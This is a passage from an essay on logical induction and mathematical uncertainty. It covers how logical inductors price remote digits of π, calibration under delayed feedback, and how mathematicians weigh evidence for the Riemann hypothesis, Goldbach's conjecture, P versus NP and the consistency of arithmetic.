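Provability induction does not help with claims of the form "the 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of π is a 7", because some are true, others are false, and nobody knows a quick way to tell which. It does apply to the nth digit, because a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n. The program can therefore list the true sentences "the 1st digit is a 3", "the 2nd digit is a 1" and so on, and the probability that an inductor gives the nth sentence on day n must approach 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise their results by saying that an inductor gives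 about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" if late digits are hard to predict. That condition fails for the nth digit on day n, so the 10% applies only to digits too remote to compute in the time available.

### One digit in ten

Suppose an inductor prices each claim about a remote digit at 0.06, and one claim in ten is true. A trader who buys one share of each pays 6 cents a share and gets back 10 cents on average, gaining 4 cents per digit, or about 400 dollars over 10,000 digits. If the price were 0.15, the trader could sell instead and gain 5 cents per digit. The only price at which neither strategy makes money is 0.10.

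This argument assumes that the trader's bets win one time in ten, including when it bets on only some of the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues make the assumption exact by considering every rule a trader could use to choose its bets. A rule gives the nth claim a weight w<sub>n</sub> between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity, so that the rule never stops betting. It must also be possible to compute the rule in polynomial time, as a continuous function of the prices so far. One rule might bet only on even-numbered days, and another might bet more heavily the further the price falls below 0.08. Let t<sub>i</sub> be 1 if φ<sub>i</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

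(w<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>t<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>) → p.

The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies says that P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches p if a program can write down the nth sentence in polynomial time, the axioms prove or refute each sentence, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p. The price of each individual sentence still eventually goes to 0 or 1, once the deductive process settles the digit.

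A sequence is "pseudorandom" here relative to a class of traders. The digits of π are fixed, and they look random only to someone who lacks the time to compute them. An earlier version of the idea appears in Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They considered a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. But about 30.1% of all powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 30.1% is a reasonable probability to assign to this one doing so. A programmer could pass the Benford test by writing 0.301 into the code. The researchers wanted an algorithm that would find the right probability by itself, both for this sequence and for any other without a usable pattern.

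Their definition of "no usable pattern" was stricter about how fast the fraction of true claims must approach p. If a rule that takes k bits to write down selects m claims, the fraction of true ones may differ from p by at most c × k × √(log log m) / √m, where c is a constant. This is roughly how far the fraction of heads in m tosses of a biased coin can drift from its expected value, with an extra allowance for complicated rules. Their algorithm passed the test, but they did not know whether its probabilities converged for independent sentences, and they asked whether one method could both pass the test and converge. Logical inductors learn pseudorandom frequencies and also converge on every sentence.

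Nobody has proved that the digits of π satisfy either definition. Émile Borel conjectured in 1909 that all ten digits appear equally often, and Roba and Podnieks (2025) note in *Digits of pi* that this is still unproved. The best evidence they report is a count by Peter Trueb, who in 2016 examined the first 22.4 trillion digits and found every frequency within two standard deviations of 1/10. Pseudorandomness is a much stronger assumption than Borel's, because it covers every efficient way of selecting digits. Trueb's computation included only 13 of the positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, far too few for a meaningful test. The 10% price therefore depends on an assumption that nearly everyone believes but that may never be proved.

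### If a faster method exists

The assumption would be false if an efficient program could predict remote digits even slightly better than chance. Suppose a program could divide the claims into two equal groups, with 15% true in one and 5% true in the other. If a reasoner priced every claim at 0.10, matching the overall frequency, a trader could gain an average of 5 cents per claim by buying in the first group and selling in the second. A logical inductor would have to move its prices towards 0.15 and 0.05. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this situation, in which the right probability varies from day to day.

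If the program could find the digits outright, provability induction would apply, and the price of each claim would approach 0 or 1 by day n. Nobody would have to discover the program or prove that it works, because a trader that uses this faster method is already on the algorithm's list. However, the trader might be so far down the list that it would take a very long time to noticeably affect prices.

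### Money tied up in open bets

The trader who made 400 dollars on 10,000 digits has to pay for its shares before the answers arrive. If every answer takes 1,000 days and the trader buys one share a day at 0.06, it will have about 1,000 bets open at once, which together cost 60 dollars. All of that money is at risk, but the amount stays roughly constant while the profits keep growing, so the trader still exploits the market.

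Suppose instead that the answer to the nth claim arrives on day 10<sup>n</sup>. By day 10,000 the trader has received four answers and has 9,996 bets open, which cost it almost 600 dollars. By day 1,000,000 it has received six answers and has almost 60,000 dollars at risk. It may well be making 4 cents per digit on average, but its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market.

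To exploit the market, the trader has to wait for answers before betting again. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof uses a trader that never has more than one share open in total. Each day, it spends a limited number of steps checking whether its earlier bets have settled, and it treats a bet as open if the check does not finish. With the delays above, it could bet on day 1, day 10 and day 10,000,000,000, which is 27 million years later. The fourth bet would come on day 10<sup>10,000,000,000</sup>, and at 4 cents a bet the trader needs 25 bets to make a dollar.

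The proof still works because the criterion has no deadline and even these profits eventually exceed any limit. Pseudorandomness must hold for every rule the trader could use, because with only an overall frequency of one in ten, the trader could lose its bets on all the few digits it selects. The delays do not change the price that the inductor approaches, but they can lengthen the time a trader needs to earn enough to correct a bad price.

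### Calibration when answers come late

The frequency theorem applies only to sequences without a usable pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues also guarantee calibration for every sequence of decidable sentences (sentences that the axioms prove or refute) that a program can write down in polynomial time. Take all the days n on which the price of the nth sentence is between 0.75 and 0.85, giving less weight to days near the edges of the range, and suppose that the total weight is infinite. If the weighted fraction of these sentences that are true converges, its limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. If it doesn't converge, it still returns infinitely often to values in or very near that range.

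A dishonest forecaster can fake calibration. Suppose that you gave 80% to 100 claims and only 70 were true. You could add 50 claims that you know to be true and give them 80% as well, so that 120 out of 150 were true, which is exactly 80%. To rule this out, the researchers prove a stronger result called recurring unbiasedness. It uses the same kind of rule for weighting claims as the definition of pseudorandomness, and it measures how far prices exceed the truth on average:

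bias<sub>n</sub> = [w<sub>1</sub>(P<sub>1</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub>) − t<sub>1</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) − t<sub>n</sub>)] / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>).

For every such rule, the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. The trick with the 50 certainties fails this test if an efficient rule can pick them out, because the forecaster's prices for those claims are 0.20 too low.

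"Infinitely often" is a much weaker guarantee than "from some day on", and the difference is due to slow feedback. For example, suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own remote digit of π. The claims in a block are all true if its digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every claim a probability of 0.50. But the fifth block has 10,000 claims, while the first four have only 1,111 in total. By the end of the fifth block, at least 90% of all claims so far are true if its digit is even, and at most 10% are true if it is odd. The frequency of true claims never settles, so a reasoner with ideal probabilities looks badly calibrated most of the time.

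No trader can profit from these swings if it has to bet on a whole block before it learns the digit. A trader that bought every claim in the fifth block would risk 5,000 dollars on a single digit, and 50,000 in the next block. A trader limited to 50 dollars can buy only 100 shares per block, and it loses as often as it wins. The criterion therefore can't rule out such large temporary biases.

Fast enough feedback restores the full guarantee. The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback has the following conditions, besides those for recurring unbiasedness:

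- There is an increasing list of days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, and the rule gives weight only to claims on those days.
- A program can settle the claim from day f(n) in time proportional to f(n + 1), so that each answer is available before the next prediction.
- f(n) is always greater than n, and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n).

The bias then converges to zero. The theorem does not require the claims to be pseudorandom or their frequency to converge. For the digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the days could be 2, 10,000 and 10<sup>20,000</sup>, where each number after the first is 100 raised to the power of the previous one. The theorem guarantees that the prices on those days are unbiased in the long run, but it does not guarantee this for all the days in between.

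### Judging forecasters fairly

The same difficulty arises for anyone who has to choose between forecasters before learning most of the answers. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies it with coin flips in place of digits. The forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The score for each prediction is the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. An honest forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance and scores 0.25 each time, while a gambler always gives heads a 100% chance and scores 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

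After five coins, the honest forecaster's total is about 2,778. If the fifth coin landed heads, the gambler's total is at most 1,111, even if the first four were all tails. The gambler seems far better, although it has no information about the coins. If a second gambler always says tails, no forecaster can match both, because it would have to favor the correct side of every coin. The usual measure in this branch of machine learning, average performance compared with the best rival, therefore fails here. Giving less weight to later predictions can fix this measure when the blocks grow tenfold, but the same correction fails when they grow faster.

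The three researchers counted a prediction only if the forecaster made it after learning the result of the last one that counted. In the coin example, this leaves at most one prediction per coin. The gambler then averages 0.5 and the honest forecaster 0.25, so the difference becomes clear after enough coins. They proved that an algorithm based on this idea comes to match the best possible predictions if one of the forecasters it consults already makes them. They offered no guarantee if the best available forecaster is merely good, and wrote that calling their bounds on how long the process takes "weak" would be an understatement. They also lacked a satisfactory definition of randomness relative to forecasters with limited time, which they needed to apply the result to fixed facts like digits.

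*Logical Induction* applies the idea to prices. A betting rule is patient, relative to some function f, if the total weight it places between day n and day f(n) never exceeds a fixed amount. This is like limiting how many shares a trader can have open while it waits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sequence looks random with frequency p to all patient rules for some suitable f, then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches p. This requirement is weaker than ordinary pseudorandomness because the sequence need not look random to impatient rules, so the theorem covers more sequences.

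For example, if f(n) always lies beyond the end of the current block of claims, a patient rule can place only limited weight on each block. Half of its bets win in the long run, provided that no efficient method can predict the remote digits. The prices of the claims must therefore approach 0.50, even though the frequency of true claims never settles. So when answers come later and later, the inductor can still arrive at the right prices, but its track record may not show that they are right.

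### Which questions are similar?

The theorems make Savage's appeal to similar claims precise for a remote digit of π, and no one has to decide which claims count as similar. The claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is a 7 is the hundredth in the sequence of claims that the 10<sup><i>n</i></sup>th digit is a 7, and it also belongs to many other sequences that a program can list. If any of these sequences contains a pattern that a trader could use forever, the prices will come to reflect it.

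The case of π establishes that a logical inductor's probabilities have good statistical behaviour in the limit, over infinite sequences of similar questions that have answers. Any single claim in a sequence could still be an exception, so a logical inductor could assign probability 1 to the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit being a 9 for as long as anyone is around to consult it.

The guarantees depend on having many similar questions and getting answers to them. Philosophers do reason by comparing cases, and a principle that gives absurd results in one case becomes less credible in the next. But it is unclear whether philosophical questions form long sequences that a program could list, or what would count as answers to enough of them to expose a biased reasoner.

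## Famous conjectures before they are settled

A famous conjecture is a single question, and nobody knows when or whether it will be answered, whereas claims about remote digits of π come in long series and calculation will eventually settle each one. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out, stayed open for 167 years. Mathematicians still had to decide how far to trust it, because many other results depended on it.

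### Any price on any day

Suppose that on 1 November 2026, a few weeks before the proof appeared, one reasoner gave the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 99% and another gave it 1%. A logical inductor could have assigned either probability on that day, so the logical induction criterion doesn't support the judgment most mathematicians would have made, that the second reasoner was foolish.

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations.

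To prove this, we suppose that a trader exploits the altered market. We can rewrite its program so that it makes no trades until after the last altered day, then places the same orders as before. (If those orders depend on the altered prices, the new program can contain a copy of those prices.) Skipping the early days changes the trader's net worth by a limited amount, so its winnings still grow without limit and its losses still have a limit. It therefore exploits the original market too. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so if the original market was one, the altered market must be one as well.

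The criterion therefore fixes no probability for any one conjecture on any one day. If the axioms can settle a conjecture, its probability must converge to 1 if they prove it and 0 if they refute it, but this limit adds no information beyond the answer itself. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that an inductor may occasionally jump to a false conclusion, such as complete certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. The inductor always corrects such a mistake eventually.

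A logical inductor's prices are more reliable for the instances of a conjecture than for the conjecture itself. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each of its instances is a theorem that a program can check, such as the claim that 1984 is the sum of two primes (1979 + 5). By provability induction, the price of the nth instance on day n approaches 1. But the price of the general claim on any given day can be any value from 0 to 1.

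### Judging habits instead of answers

One defense of the criterion is that a single probability is the wrong thing to judge, as MacFie (2017) argues in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. The best possible answer to a single yes-or-no question is 100% if the claim is true and 0% if it is false, and a one-line program can print either number. By that standard, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, anyone who wrote down "100%" in 1859 for no reason was an ideal reasoner about it. To distinguish skill from luck, we have to look at how a method performs on many questions. MacFie thinks it is sensible to judge people this way because they tend to use the same rules of thumb from one problem to the next.

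The argument is right about luck, but mathematicians need probabilities for single claims now. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, describes how they use them. Someone who wants to prove that A implies C often looks for a statement B such that A implies B and B implies C. There may be several candidates for B, so the mathematician has to guess which is most likely to be true, try it, and decide when to give up. A guarantee that their probabilities will become good after some unknown time doesn't help them make that choice.

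It is also unclear which questions to group together. MacFie lists this as one reason two sensible people could disagree about a conjecture's probability. Two collections of results from October 2026 illustrate the problem.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, picked 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to an AI model and passed the unsolved ones to two stronger models in turn. The models left 75 conjectures unresolved and proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, so 56% of the resolved conjectures came out false. The researchers warn against treating these as newly solved problems. The models checked each other's work, and 84% of the answers passed. Many of the counterexamples also relied on careless wording. For one conjecture in number theory, a model offered the trivial group, which has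 only one element and which the people who posed the conjecture probably never meant to include.

The other collection consists of more prominent problems. OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published solutions to 372 of them on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples, 21% of the solutions. The share of refuted conjectures may be higher, because some of the general proofs also refute a conjecture. But the two collections could still give very different base rates for conjectures that turn out to be false.

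Neither number seems right for a conjecture that mathematicians have tried and failed to settle for a century. In the random sample, the first model found 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs. The third model, which worked only on the conjectures the other two had failed to resolve, found 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs. The share of proofs would rise in this way if easy counterexamples were found early, and a conjecture would then become more credible by surviving. But 17 cases are too few to establish this, and mathematicians usually have much more specific evidence about a conjecture.

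### What mathematicians count as evidence

The mathematician George Pólya described many patterns of non-deductive reasoning in the 1950s. In the most common one, a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and much more credible if that consequence was otherwise unlikely. Gowers follows the philosopher David Corfield in reading Pólya's patterns as a form of Bayesian reasoning. If a conjecture A implies B, then learning B raises the probability of A from Pr(A) to Pr(A) / Pr(B). If you give A a probability of 50% and B a probability of 90%, learning that B is true raises A only to 56%. If you instead give B 55%, it raises A to 91%.

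This helps explain why mathematicians are so confident in Goldbach's conjecture. Computers have verified it for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the philosopher Alan Baker argued that this should not impress us much, since almost all numbers are larger. Gowers thinks most mathematicians would agree if they knew nothing else, but a much more detailed prediction persuades them that the conjecture is true.

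The primes behave in many ways as if someone had picked them at random. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, so a simple model treats each number as prime independently with probability 1/ln n. Under that model, even numbers would be prime as often as odd ones, so a better version excludes every number with a small divisor and raises the probability for the rest to compensate. The better model predicts how many ways a given even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For example, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. Tables of actual counts match these predictions very closely. Gowers says this match leaves virtually no room for doubt about Goldbach's conjecture, because the predictions were precise and could easily have failed.

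Numerical evidence is much weaker without a model behind it. The number e<sup>π√163</sup> is not a whole number, but anyone who computed only its first twelve decimal places, 262,537,412,640,768,743.999999999999, would reasonably conclude that it was. The next digits are 25. Advanced number theory explains the near miss. A more famous example is a standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to x. It gives too high a number for every x that anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it also gives too low a number infinitely often. The first underestimate is probably near 10<sup>316</sup>.

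Gowers proposes to explain these judgements by the principle that whenever something surprising holds in mathematics, there is a reason for it. On this view, a mathematician who calls a conjecture "probably true" is estimating whether there are reasons for it, which makes sense even though its truth was never a matter of chance. Gowers applies the principle to the widely held belief that all ten digits of π occur equally often in the long run. He argues that any bias would need an explanation, and that almost all the explanations he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits.

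The principle applies only to natural statements. Gowers illustrates this with Ramsey numbers. The kth Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party has either k people who all know each other or k who are all strangers. He makes up the formula (2 + cos(π log<sub>2</sub> k)/10)<sup>k</sup>, which equals 2.1<sup>k</sup> when k is an even power of 2 and 1.9<sup>k</sup> when it is an odd power. If the Ramsey numbers were close to C<sup>k</sup> for some constant C and one enormous k, most specialists would expect this to continue, but nobody would expect the same of the made-up formula if it were close at that k. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", the problem of saying which patterns we may extend to new cases. Gowers answers that a statement is more natural the fewer arbitrary constants it needs.

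### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at each negative even number and at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that those other points, which are complex numbers, all have real part 1/2. An equivalent statement is that the primes stray from their expected density about as much as a random set would. Before the proof, Gowers reported the following evidence:

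- Computers had found no counterexample with an imaginary part below about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>.
- Andrew Odlyzko had checked 175 million consecutive zeros with imaginary parts around 10<sup>20</sup>, in regions where a counterexample seemed more likely.
- Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeros have real part 1/2. It is hard to think of a natural reason why a large share of them would lie exactly on a line and the rest would not.
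- There are many similar functions with their own versions of the hypothesis, and some of these versions were already theorems.
- Peter Sarnak pointed out that mathematicians had proved a good number of the hypothesis's consequences by other methods, and had refuted none.

Informed people still disagreed. Odlyzko was agnostic even after all that computation, because the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the 10<sup>20</sup>th zero is not typical of what happens further out. Ivić (2003), in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, regarded the numerical evidence as perhaps the most important concrete reason to believe the hypothesis, but warned against relying on such evidence in this field and gave four reasons for doubt. Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, replied that such arguments usually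 take the form "it would be surprising if X", and tried to show that each X is not surprising. He also suggested, partly as a joke, a companion paper on the lack of good reasons to believe the hypothesis. *Notes on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2017) describes opinion as overwhelmingly favourable and the published arguments as weak.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement that it has "full confidence" in the proof. The majority had correctly believed that the hypothesis was true, but forecasters were badly wrong about when it would be proved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer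 Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier they had still expected a resolution around 2035. All the evidence about zeros and primes concerned whether the hypothesis was true, and very little of it helped to predict when someone would prove it.

### The fastest way to multiply

The other belief, that no multiplication method is faster than the one children learn, turned out to be false. That method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. According to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026), mathematicians held this belief for millennia, until a 23-year-old student found a faster method in 1960. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough. For numbers with a million digits, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey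 and van der Hoeven, presents a method that achieves this.

No one had proved a limit. The evidence for one was that nobody had found a faster method, and that n log n looks like the kind of answer mathematics tends to produce. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, discusses the appeal of such "pretty" bounds. One of its examples is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman wants a short route through a set of towns. In 1976 two researchers independently found fast methods that always give a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, and some people thought 1.5 was the best possible. In 2020 a team improved it to 1.5 − 1/10<sup>36</sup>. Nobody thinks this number is optimal, and one of the team, Nathan Klein, now favours 4/3, another "pretty" bound.

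Failed searches are also weak evidence. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) illustrates this with the puzzle of whether one can walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. Each failed attempt rules out one route and gives almost no information about the others. Euler showed that no route could work by counting the bridges at each piece of land, but nobody had a similar argument for multiplication.

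In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that its model found, which multiplies integers in fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that n log n was "widely believed to be optimal". He calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" but plausible, and notes that most of the other surprising results released with it had at least been expected to be true.

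The first version of the algorithm saves almost nothing. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists its complexity as n × (log n)<sup>1−ε</sup>, where ε is about 1.6 × 10<sup>−55</sup>. If we ignore constant factors, the saving reaches 1% only when log n itself has more than 10<sup>52</sup> digits. No experiment could have detected a difference that small. The belief about multiplication had never been put to a test comparable to the many that the Riemann hypothesis had passed and could have failed.

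Related beliefs failed in the same few weeks, some because they were too optimistic and others because they were too pessimistic. Many researchers expected the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices to grow only slightly faster than n². Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports OpenAI's result from November that the correct exponent is 9/4, so matrix multiplication is slower than they had hoped. The fast Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, had taken about n log n operations since 1965. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) explains that the minimum number in the standard theoretical model is about n√(log n). The new formulas are also elegant, so perhaps mathematicians were right to expect a simple formula but chose the wrong one.

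The Riemann hypothesis and integer multiplication are too few cases to judge anyone's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 95% to each of two unrelated claims will get at least one wrong about one time in ten. The mistaken expectations about multiplication, matrices and Fourier transforms are more worrying, because similar habits of thought produced all three.

### P versus NP

P versus NP, the most important open question in computer science, also concerns whether faster methods exist. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding the factors of a large product of two primes seems hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.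 Thousands of problems are "NP-complete", which means a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Most experts believe that P and NP are different, and Gowers calls this almost certain. He quotes an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Researchers have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete and have found fast methods for thousands of others. If even one problem belonged to both groups, P would equal NP. None has been found, although the two groups sometimes come extremely close. For instance, given a long list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with three different variables, a fast method can always satisfy about 7/8 of them. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast method could guarantee any larger fraction whenever all the conditions can be met together, P would equal NP.

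A minority disagrees. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, said in 2014 that he had come to believe P equals NP. He reasoned that a polynomial can have an enormous exponent, so a huge number of algorithms count as "fast", and he found it hard to believe that every one of them fails. He doubted that anyone could ever use one that succeeds.

Aaronson's evidence is much weaker against this view. If the only fast methods for NP-complete problems are too complicated for people to find, the two lists would stay separate even if P equals NP. The thousands of tests are also not independent, since each NP-complete problem can be translated into any other. Still, the belief that P and NP differ has better support than the belief about multiplication ever had, because Aaronson can point to places where a contradiction could have appeared. The disagreement is partly about how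 much to infer from the methods people have found. The multiplication result gives some reason for caution, though improving on n log n by a tiny factor is a much smaller achievement than solving every problem in NP quickly.

The logical induction criterion cannot settle the argument, since a logical inductor could agree with either Knuth or Aaronson today.

### Estimates from assumed independence

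The random model of the primes suggests a different approach that does give a probability for a single case. A number near 10<sup>12</sup> has about a 1 in 27.6 chance of being prime, because ln(10<sup>12</sup>) is about 27.6. If the two events were independent, the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime would be about 1 in 763.

They are not quite independent, because small divisors link them:

- **Divisor 2.** Independence gives a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that both numbers are odd. The true chance is 1/2, because n and n + 2 are always odd together. This doubles the estimate.
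- **Divisor 3.** Independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3. The true chance is 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4.
- **Larger primes.** The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer to 1 as the primes grow.

The product of all these factors is about 1.32, which raises the chance to about 1 in 578. G. H. Hardy and Littlewood published this correction in 1923. When we apply it to all numbers up to 10<sup>12</sup>, it predicts 1,870,559,867 pairs of twin primes, and the actual count is 1,870,585,220.

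The calculation corrects for every way that divisibility by a fixed number links whether n is prime to whether n + 2 is prime, then assumes there are no other links. The only justification for this assumption is that nobody knows of another link and the predictions have been very accurate. The argument does not prove that the formula stays accurate beyond the numbers checked, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

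Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, propose turning this style of reasoning into a general theory. They want an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. With no arguments, it would treat quantities as unrelated. If someone then pointed out a connection, as Hardy and Littlewood did with small divisors, it would revise its guess. They list properties that a good estimator should have, but none of the candidates they considered has all of them.

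The same reasoning can answer an old question about π. Kurt Gödel once remarked that we can estimate the probability of some general claims about whole numbers. His example was that for every n there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and n²th digits of π, which he said becomes more probable as we check more values of n. As MacFie recounts, the philosopher George Boolos wondered whether such a probability makes sense, and for which n it would exceed 0.999. We can calculate it if we treat the digits as independent. We start at n = 2, since there is nothing between the first digit and itself. For n = 2, only the third digit matters, and it is a 1. For n = 3, the claim fails only if five digits are all 0, which has a chance of 1 in 100,000. For n = 4, eleven digits would all have to be 0, and the chances shrink so fast after this that they barely affect the total. The probability of Gödel's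 claim is therefore about 0.99999 once we have seen the third digit.

For Goldbach's conjecture, this approach gives a probability extremely close to 1. An even number just above 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> should be the sum of two primes in more than 10<sup>15</sup> ways. If the random model is right, the chance that some larger even number is not the sum of two primes is less than 1 in 10<sup>600,000,000,000,000</sup>. Nobody should be that confident, because the model could be wrong, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of that is far larger than the chance of a counterexample under the model. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined a paper from around the year 2100 whose abstract announces that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999. Justifying the model would be the hard part of such a paper, and MacFie expects that some subjectivity would remain.

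Assuming independence can also give the wrong answer. For example, it predicts that there are infinitely many ways for two positive cubes to add up to a third, but mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that there are none. For each m, there are about m pairs of cubes in which the larger is m³. Cubes near the sum of such a pair are roughly 4m² apart, so each sum would have a chance of about 1/(4m²) of being a cube. That gives about 1/(4m) expected solutions for each m, and the total, 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), grows without limit. The calculation ignores a hidden structure in the cubes, and an estimator without information about that structure would remain confident in the wrong answer.

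Gowers's principle predicts that there will be such a structure behind every large failure of independence. Neyman (2025), in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turned this idea into a precise conjecture. For example, a circuit might rearrange all strings of 30 bits, so that each output comes from exactly one input. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. By chance, one in 1,024 of their outputs should also end in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand cases where the input and output both do. If a circuit has no such case, that is either an incredible coincidence or a sign of structure. Neyman's conjecture is that every such circuit has a short explanation that a fast program can recognise, and that for most random circuits the same program would accept no explanation.

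A heuristic estimator can give a number for a single conjecture now, along with the reasons behind it, but with no guarantee that the number is accurate, whereas a logical inductor has such guarantees only in the long run. The two can be combined by including a heuristic, such as the formula for twin primes, in a trader's program. The trader will then take money from any market whose prices persistently fail to reflect a profitable pattern in the answers. This still requires the answers to become available, which won't happen for questions that the axioms don't settle.

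## The consistency of arithmetic, which the axioms cannot settle

Peano arithmetic is consistent if its axioms do not imply a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Almost every mathematician believes that it is consistent. If they are right, nobody can prove it from the axioms alone, so a deductive process that works from those axioms will never output the answer.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency. Numbers can stand for strings of symbols, including proofs, so some sentences about numbers are in effect sentences about proofs. Gödel built a sentence G that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic does not prove G. If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a given proof is a calculation that can be done within arithmetic. They would then be proving "not G" as well, so they would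 be inconsistent. This argument can itself be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so the axioms prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G". If they also proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, they would prove G and therefore be inconsistent. They don't prove that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent either, as long as everything they prove is true of the whole numbers.

Let Con stand for the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is independent of the axioms. The axioms cannot refute "not Con", even if it is false, because they hold for more than the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They also hold for larger structures, called non-standard, that contain extra "numbers" beyond all of these. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers behaves like the code for a proof of 0 = 1. Nobody could write out this "proof", but the axioms don't rule it out.

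### A doubt that never goes away

The price of Con converges, like every price in a logical inductor, but it cannot converge to 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 0.50, another when it fell below 0.25, another below 0.125, and so on. The shares would cost less than 1 dollar in total, but their number would grow without limit. Because the deductive process never refutes Con, there would always be plausible worlds in which each share is worth 1 dollar. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

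The price of the sentence asserting that arithmetic is consistent cannot converge to 1 either. If it did, a trader could sell one share when the price rose above 0.50, another above 0.75, another above 0.875, and so on. The trader would risk less than 1 dollar in total, and its winnings would be unlimited in the plausible worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent. The limit price of every independent sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism.

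Neither trader ever receives a payout. The trader who sells Con gets rich only in worlds that most mathematicians consider impossible, but those winnings still count under the logical induction criterion. As a result, a reasoner who became certain of Con after seeing only the theorems of Peano arithmetic would violate the criterion, even though Con is true. One defense of the criterion is that mathematicians who are certain of Con usually rely on something other than those theorems, such as a mental picture of the whole numbers in which the axioms are obviously true.

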